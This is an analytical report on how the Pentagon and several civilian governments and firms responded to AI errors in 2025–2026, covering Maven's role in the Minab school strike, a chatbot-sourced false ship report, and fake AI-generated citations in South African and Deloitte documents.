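Palantir's Maven Smart System is the software the Pentagon uses to find targets and plan strikes. In Iran it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and recommended to commanders how to attack and with what weapon.

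The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Claude is only one part of the larger Maven system, so Defense One (2026) cautions against describing the military's targeting as "a Claude-based system".

Senior officials had committed to AI well before the strike on the school. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to more than $1 billion, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy for adopting AI faster. In it he promised to give the leading American models to the department's three million staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

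The department had also removed a check on its targeting. A 2022 strategy called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

### The school in Minab

A Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during morning lessons. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, including about 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was once inside the base, but satellite images show that a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The school also had its own website.

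The best-supported explanation is that the military relied on an out-of-date record. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly took the coordinates from that record without checking it against recent images, according to Just Security. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military's preliminary finding was much the same, according to Futurism.

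At least one analyst noticed the mistake in 2019 and recorded the changes at the site, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems didn't share it, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder.

That date makes it hard to blame the strike mainly on the staff cuts, because the wrong record also went uncorrected during the three years or so in which the civilian-protection policies were in force. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies, since abandoned, would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. They may be right in general, and better planning before the war might still have caught the error.

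AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation had found several failures, including the old record, rushed timetables and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Other officials told the New York Times that the bombing was human error, regardless of what the investigation found about AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

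These accounts could all be true at once. Maven may have recommended a target from a record that people had failed to update, and someone may have approved it. But the accounts affect trust in Maven differently. If the record was the whole problem, a paper map made from it would have led to the same strike, and the error is little evidence about the software. If officers approved the target because the recommendation looked authoritative, or because they had only moments to look at it, the military should have less confidence in how it uses Maven, even if the software worked as designed.

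An outdated record in a shared database is also a reason to doubt other targets. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If one record in 1,000 were as out of date as Minab's, a list that long would include about 13 such sites. Nobody has published the true rate.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. But the pace of the war doesn't fully explain the lack of a check. If an analyst needed an hour to compare old and recent satellite images of a site, 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts could have checked all 13,000 targets over the 38 days. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have needed about three times as many analysts, but planners had presumably prepared many of those targets before the war.

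### What the Pentagon did next

In March Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that the military was still investigating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment. An unnamed official said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public that the military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault.

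On 11 March, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised AI for doing in seconds work that had taken hours or days. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that he also said a human always makes the final decision about what to strike. His statement addresses the fear that machines choose targets by themselves, but not what reportedly went wrong at Minab, where people approved a strike based on a false record.

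In a memo the same month, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed the Pentagon's leaders to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of the financial year in September. This status is meant to secure long-term funding. Reuters had reported the memo by 20 March, less than three weeks after the strike.

An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site, but that more than 120 days later the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The findings were still unpublished when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November.

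Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarised in September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more publicly available information and has tightened its rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

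These changes fit the reported cause. A check that included public information might have found the school's website. But Maven still can't correct an out-of-date record in the military's main intelligence databases, so the same false record could appear again in the next plan. Some defence officials and outside experts remain worried about this.

The Pentagon has not published any test of the new checks, so outsiders can't tell how well they work. A useful test would have to measure false alarms as well as missed errors. Suppose again that 13 of 13,000 planned targets rest on out-of-date records. If the software catches nine in ten of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other targets, it will raise about 270 alarms, of which only about 12 will be real. Analysts who find that 22 of every 23 alarms are false may start to dismiss them. But 270 alarms in 38 days is only about seven a day, so a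 small team could investigate each one properly if commanders were willing to delay the strike.

The Pentagon also cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work on civilian harm, as Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. This may be the most damaging part of the response for anyone who wants to know if Maven is good enough, because the Pentagon can't calculate an error rate without records of its mistakes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards.

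### The Chinese ship

CNN reported the second failure on 18 September, months after it happened. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in the spring stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship.

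US commanders called off an operation to board a ship after an analyst at a special operations command found that the intelligence report behind the operation had come from AI, and that a chatbot had wrongly identified the ship's cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed troops were preparing to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. One source said that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

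CNN's account is plausible and has several sources, but they are all anonymous, and the military has published nothing to confirm it. The account also does not establish how serious the chatbot's error was. The chatbot may have misread an ambiguous cargo document, as a tired analyst might, or it may have invented the cargo, which should sharply lower trust.

The chatbot's error was the first of several failures. An analyst accepted its answer, the report went out to other commands, and officers planned an armed operation before anyone established where the claim had come from. If every report had been required to state which claims came from a chatbot and what evidence supported them, any recipient could have questioned the claim much earlier.

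Better chatbots would help, but they can't replace such a rule in an organisation this big. If each of the department's three million staff asked a chatbot one question a day, and only one answer in a million led to a false report that others acted on, there would still be three a day. People write false intelligence reports too, so the military can't tell whether chatbots have made things worse without knowing how often people do this.

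The military kept the near miss secret, so few people beyond those directly involved could have learned from it. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, so if one command tightened its rules after the incident, that would not necessarily have changed the rules elsewhere. The public record does not show whether the analyst's command restricted chatbots afterwards.

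### Congress

Politicians began asking about AI almost at once. By 12 March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to the Pentagon about the school, according to Air Force Times. The House members asked whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. By then the strike was a visible failure for Maven, whatever the investigation might conclude.

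The ship story led to a stronger demand. Within four days of CNN's report, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to let inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, investigate both incidents with unrestricted access. They also asked whether the government had hidden other serious failures of AI targeting (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). The senators relied on press reports, so their letter is not independent evidence that the reports are true.

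The senators accepted that AI has a place in intelligence analysis, but wanted standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of the reports sent out. No institution could meet that standard, and analysts working without AI can't avoid every error either. A more practical demand would be a published error rate, with stricter checks on any report that might lead to the use of force.

They also objected to the Pentagon's treatment of an AI company that had resisted the use of its products in fully autonomous strikes. If the military drops a supplier over such a dispute, its reliance on that supplier's model will fall for reasons unrelated to errors.

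In October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Donald Trump about his own use of chatbots and asked for a private briefing by 11 November (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They cited the school and the ship as other examples of misuse. They also quoted press reports that Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Of these cases, this comes closest to a leader asking AI for a forecast.

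Their letter also shows how easily people can conflate different systems. Raskin and Garcia raised the possibility that the military had killed the children on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", but according to the reports, the main cause was an old database record that fed into a targeting system. Grok, Maven and the analyst's chatbot share few known faults. A reader could still end up distrusting all three, which would be an example of algorithmic transference.

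The politicians who wrote these letters were in the minority party, so they could ask for documents but generally couldn't compel their release. They also had political reasons to criticise the administration. Their distrust is therefore poor evidence of how much the officials who control the military's use of Maven trust it.

### Airwars and the early use of Maven

Maven had been in use for years before most people knew about it. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the Pentagon continued it with Palantir, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war.

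Shabibi also recounts an American attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two farm workers and blew off a third man's arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only this year, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If the vehicle was civilian, as the survivor says, outsiders could not take this error into account when judging Maven for seven years.

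Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published jointly with The Intercept, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The table gives the totals relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and adds deaths per strike.

| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
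|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum count) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths reflect the greater number of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the rise from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5 about a quarter of the time.

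Maven may have increased the number of strikes by finding targets faster, but a policy change also increased it. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules for strikes. Shabibi concedes that AI's part in civilian harm is almost impossible to establish, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous for civilians. They are better evidence that it didn't make them safer, because safer strikes should have meant fewer deaths per strike, and Airwars found no sign of this.

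### Did the military rely on AI any less?

Among senior officials, reliance on AI did not visibly fall. On 22 September, four days after CNN's report, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and spoke of "magic on the battlefield".

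The number of Maven users is a poor measure of how much weight people give its advice. Mazol said the Pentagon was extending the system to all commands and to the National Guard, so many of the new users may never choose a target. If the reported changes are real, officers now spend longer on each planned target and check it against more sources. Maven could then be gaining users even though officers give each recommendation less weight.

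The fall in the number of strikes is also weak evidence that the military became more cautious after Minab. American forces made about 500 strikes a day in the first 11 days of the war, and the totals imply fewer than 300 a day over the next 27. But armed forces usually start with the targets they have already prepared, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

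The war gave commanders a strong reason to keep Maven, whatever they thought of it. Planning 340 strikes a day with a process that took hours or days for each target would have required many more staff. Commanders can restrict a system during a war, as they did with Patriot's firing in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but restricting Maven would have meant far fewer strikes. There was no such reason to keep using chatbots in intelligence reports, since an analyst can read a cargo document without one.

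The Pentagon's earlier commitments also make its decisions hard to interpret. Officials had probably been preparing to make Maven permanent long before February, so the March memo shows only that the strike did not stop them. The number of users may have doubled because of orders from superiors. Neither the memo nor the increase in users shows that the failure increased anyone's trust.

Secrecy probably also skews the public record toward expansions of AI use and away from restrictions. Officials announce at conferences that the number of users has doubled, but a commander who told staff to stop acting on one kind of Maven recommendation would have no reason to say so publicly and might not be allowed to. The officers Lushenko surveyed in 2023 lost more trust because of civilian deaths than because of poor precision. Some daily Maven users may therefore trust it less than they did in January,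 but nobody has published a survey that would show this.

Investigators could answer most of these questions from the military's files. They could compare the share of Maven's recommendations that officers rejected before and after 28 February, and how long officers spent on each one. They could also count the planned targets that officers removed after the new reviews, and check whether any command changed its rules on chatbots between the spring and September, while the public knew nothing about the ship.

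They could also ask who has the power to pause the system. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Banking rules require supervisors to respond once a model has failed a set number of times. Maven's users had no equivalent of the banking rule on 28 February, so the leaders who decided to keep using the system were fighting a war with it and had already promised to expand it.

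## What have civilian governments and companies done after AI errors?

Civilian institutions whose AI errors became public in 2025 and 2026 usually withdrew a document or disciplined someone, then kept using AI under new rules. Most of the documented errors are references to nonexistent books and papers, which a chatbot can invent while drafting or tidying a text. Outsiders catch these errors easily because anyone can check whether a book exists. These cases are only a rough guide to how leaders would react to a bad forecast.

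### South Africa's AI policy

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page draft were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. On 24 April, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. News24 reported the false references on 25 April, and Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that he thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly.

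By late May the department had suspended two officials. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that they had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. She also said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the false references were in it.

Which remedy would work depends on the cause. If ChatGPT invented the references during editing, a rule that staff must disclose AI use might have alerted a reviewer. If the references came from the Chilean document, only someone who looked them up would have noticed. At five minutes each, checking all 67 would have taken less than six hours.

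The department did not ban chatbots, and it does not treat AI use itself as misconduct. Malatsi said there was nothing inherently wrong with using AI. The department is writing rules on disclosing AI use, checking the output and deciding who is responsible for it, and it wants checks that don't depend on staff admitting they used AI. Department staff will write the new draft, with advice from seven unpaid outside experts. When MPs asked whether the government had the ability to lead policy in this area, Malatsi said it did not.

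The new draft is running late. In May the department planned to publish it in January 2027. By September Malatsi was promising to put it before Cabinet by the end of March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). At the end of October an official said the public would not see it before March, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). The department had intended the national policy to be the framework for the government's own use of AI, so withdrawing it also delayed some of the rules that might prevent a repeat.

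South Africa's Department of Home Affairs had a similar scandal at the end of April, when News24 found that 102 of the 148 references in its white paper on citizenship and immigration were hallucinations, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). Cabinet had just approved the paper. In a statement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department announced that it was suspending two senior officials and adding AI checks and declarations to its approval process. It also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the same statement, it praised the benefits of AI and said it had to adapt to keep up.

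About 9% of the references in the AI policy were false, compared with 69% in the white paper. Yet the government withdrew the whole AI policy but only the white paper's reference list. Home Affairs argued that someone had attached the list afterwards and that the text never cited it. That is a fair reason to keep the text, but it leaves unclear what evidence the white paper is based on.

The difference probably has more to do with how hard each document was to withdraw than with how many errors it contained. The AI policy was a draft still open for public comment, whereas the white paper had already been through consultation and Cabinet. A minister can also hardly defend careless AI use in a policy about AI.

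### Deloitte's report for Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare claimants. Deloitte delivered the A$439,000 report in July 2025. In August a welfare academic told a journalist that it contained many errors. CFO Dive reported that these included research papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day.

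In a letter to the finance department in September, Deloitte (2025) explained that its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own chatbot built on OpenAI's models, just before publication to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Using a chatbot to complete citations was risky because, given an author's name and half a title, it can easily make up the rest.

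The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's computer code, but there was a dispute over whether the firm had disclosed its other uses of AI. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025) reported in November that the department had rebuked the firm for claiming it had admitted using AI, and that Deloitte then corrected the claim.

Deloitte also gave two accounts of its checks. In the September letter it said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies but had missed some errors. In the apology that Deloitte (2025) sent the employment department on 14 October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If staff followed the process, Deloitte needs a better one, but if they skipped it, Deloitte needs a way to notice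 when that happens.

The employment department published a corrected version of Deloitte's report in October and corrected it again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). It kept the recommendations and said the substance had not changed. An academic critic replied, in an article reproduced in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method. False citations added while formatting a finished report are weak evidence against its analysis. But Deloitte conceded in its September letter that reviewers had missed some errors in AI output, and the concession covers the code-analysis tool as well as the chatbot. The department could settle whether the analysis is reliable by having an engineer recheck a sample of the findings about the code.

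Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, which CFO Dive put at about US$60,000, or roughly a fifth of the total. If outsiders caught one in ten faulty reports, the expected refund would be about 2% of the fee. That is a small penalty for skipping a check, although the bad publicity must have cost Deloitte more.

In December 2025 Australia's finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). No outcome appears to be public. The department has suspended another supplier, the research firm McNair yellowSquares, from the same list for a year over incidents that an independent report blamed on one employee. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in February, mentions that suspension but none for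 Deloitte. It lists at least four Deloitte contracts active in late 2025, worth about A$27 million in total, including one with the finance department itself. Some of these probably predate the scandal, so they are poor evidence that officials still trusted the firm.

The Australian government's main response was to change its contracts. The Department of Finance said in an email about its new templates that agencies must now state whether a consultant may use AI. Consultants who are allowed to may use only systems the agency has approved, and must check the output and keep detailed records. The email doesn't name Deloitte, but the rules closely fit its case. According to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, another clause makes consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

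These rules would have prohibited Deloitte from running the citations through a chatbot that the employment department had not approved. But an agency that suspected a breach would have to rely largely on the consultant's own records. Looking up the references would be more reliable and would not require anyone's cooperation.

The government also discourages agencies from refusing AI altogether. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (July 2026) advises agencies to consider that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. The passage has no similar warning about errors. Within a year of the scandal, each agency could approve or refuse a consultant's use of AI, and the official advice leaned towards approval.

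### Errors that changed less

Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search its policy documents. It introduced the summaries in April 2026. Staff checked 203 of them and 45 failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reported in October that these spot checks had found a higher error rate than the pilot, and that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July.

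A sample of 203 is big enough to estimate the failure rate, which is probably between 17% and 28% if staff chose the summaries at random. But checking 0.3% of summaries leaves almost all the faulty ones uncorrected, and decision-makers read the summaries when deciding whether someone can stay in the country. The Home Office had these results before the campaigners did, and it kept the tool in use.

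The Open Rights Group has called on the Home Office to suspend both AI asylum tools, the Electronic Immigration Network reported on 14 October in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The tools were still running later that month. Campaigners made the errors public less than two months ago, so the Home Office may still change its practice.

Some institutions hold the person who used the AI responsible. In November 2026 the US Justice Department's ethics office revealed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible professional discipline over their use of AI, according to the ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Such a referral may make other lawyers more careful, but it does not determine which AI tools they may use.

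After lawyers cited invented cases in court, South African judges resolved in July 2026 to finalise a policy with clear rules on which uses of AI are allowed and which are prohibited. The policy was still a draft in October, according to *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026). In the meantime one judge had used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments in a case, so the lawyers' errors had not put every judge off using AI.

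### Weather agencies

The US National Hurricane Center and Britain's Met Office run AI models beside older ones and score both. The older models use physics equations to predict changes in the atmosphere, while the AI models learn patterns from past weather. Because both kinds forecast the same storms, staff soon know whether the AI missed something that the older model caught.

Neither agency appears to have had an AI failure as public as the Met Office's failure to forecast the storm of 1987, so nobody knows how either would respond to one. Kirstine Dale, the Met Office's chief AI officer, says the agency is exploring ways to blend the two kinds of model and will evaluate any change before introducing it, which commits it to judging AI on its record. As with the Bank of England's blended forecasts, the Met Office will need to keep the separate versions to learn from errors.

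The British public is much warier of AI weather forecasts than the forecasters are. In a Met Office survey of 6,000 adults, 11% were very confident in AI forecasts and 30% in established methods, according to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI*. The shares expressing any confidence were 49.4% and 87.7%. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of the gap, since people have had decades to judge ordinary forecasts and have seldom knowingly used an AI one.

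The gap still matters to the agency. Edward Pope, who led the study, argues that better forecasts will help only if people trust them and act on them. After a missed storm, many people might blame the AI even if the physics-based model had also missed it. The Met Office could answer them by publishing each model's forecast, provided it had already done so for ordinary days.

### Companies

Deloitte, the best-documented company case, shows no sign of having given up AI. In October it promised "appropriate actions" under its internal policies but did not say what these were. It has a strong commercial reason to continue, because AI saves staff time and because its biggest Australian client warns agencies that excluding AI may cost more.

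Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review such work as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That is a reasonable minimum for effort, but it may lead reviewers to miss invented sources, because someone reviewing an intern's report looks for misunderstandings and weak arguments and usually assumes that the cited books exist.

The public knows so much about the Deloitte case because the client was a government, which had to release the firm's letters under freedom-of-information law. A retailer that over-orders stock because of an AI forecast has no such duty. Zillow had to report its losses, but most bad forecasts cost far less.

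To learn how companies usually respond, researchers would have to ask the same managers about AI errors and AI use at least twice, perhaps a year apart. A single survey would be misleading because managers who had stopped using a tool might blame an error for a decision they made to save money. Firms that use AI most will also report the most errors, since they give it more chances to make them.

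### Dropped, restricted, checked or unchanged

The table sorts six responses by how the use of AI changed. "Restricted" means some uses are forbidden, or someone can forbid them. "Checked" means the institution kept AI and added disclosure or verification.

| Institution | What it did about the error | AI use afterwards | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's communications department | Withdrew the policy, suspended two officials | Allowed, with rules on disclosure and checking to come | Checked |
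| South Africa's Home Affairs department | Withdrew the reference list, suspended two officials | Allowed, with declarations and checks to come | Checked |
| South African courts | Resolved to finalise a policy | Draft rules on permitted and prohibited uses | Restricted, once adopted |
| Australian government | Took back part of the fee | Each agency allows or refuses a consultant's use of AI | Restricted |
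| Deloitte | Apologised, corrected the report | No announced limit | Unchanged, as far as outsiders can tell |
| UK Home Office | No announced action | Continued | Unchanged |

None of the six institutions dropped AI. The US military also kept its tools after the errors of 2026 and added checks. But even if these six were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about 39% of institutions dropping AI after an error.

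Continuing to use AI after these errors was mostly reasonable. By 2025 chatbots were well known for inventing sources, especially older models like the ones behind MyAssist, so one more invented source should hardly have changed anyone's view of the technology. It was better evidence that nobody was checking the output. Checking also takes little time. One person could check even the 148 references in the immigration white paper in about 12 hours.

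Forecasts can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up in advance whether a 70% chance of a coup is right. A ministry embarrassed by a forecast therefore can't promise that a quick check will catch the next mistake, so leaders are probably less tolerant of failed forecasts than these cases suggest.

The new disclosure rules may also reduce reliance on AI in a way their designers don't intend. In Almog's study, freelancers followed useful AI advice less often when the person rating them could see that they were relying on it. Officials who have watched two colleagues lose their posts, even temporarily, have more reason to worry than those freelancers did. Some will avoid AI where it would help them, and others will use it without declaring it.

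### How press reports distort the count

In South Africa and Australia, the institutions learned of the errors from outsiders. Malatsi told MPs that his department discovered the false citations only after the media reported them, according to iAfrica. The US Justice Department is an exception, because its own ethics office disclosed the referrals.

Relying on outsiders to find AI errors skews the record towards published documents with errors that a stranger can check. In *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, the journalist Bhattacharya (June 2026) described five cases of AI-generated text or citations getting into official or semi-official documents. A misleading AI forecast in a confidential memo would probably not appear on such a list, although it could do more harm than a false footnote.

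The press also favours dramatic responses, as it did with the older forecasting tools. The table therefore probably omits some institutions that quietly dropped AI after an error and many that fixed the error and carried on, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

Home Affairs may soon have a much better count of its own faulty documents, because its lawyers are reviewing every policy document since November 2022, including those that no journalist has read. If the department publishes how many documents they examined and how many contained invented references, outsiders could estimate how often the press misses such errors. The department could also ask the staff who wrote the faulty documents whether they still use AI, and for what.
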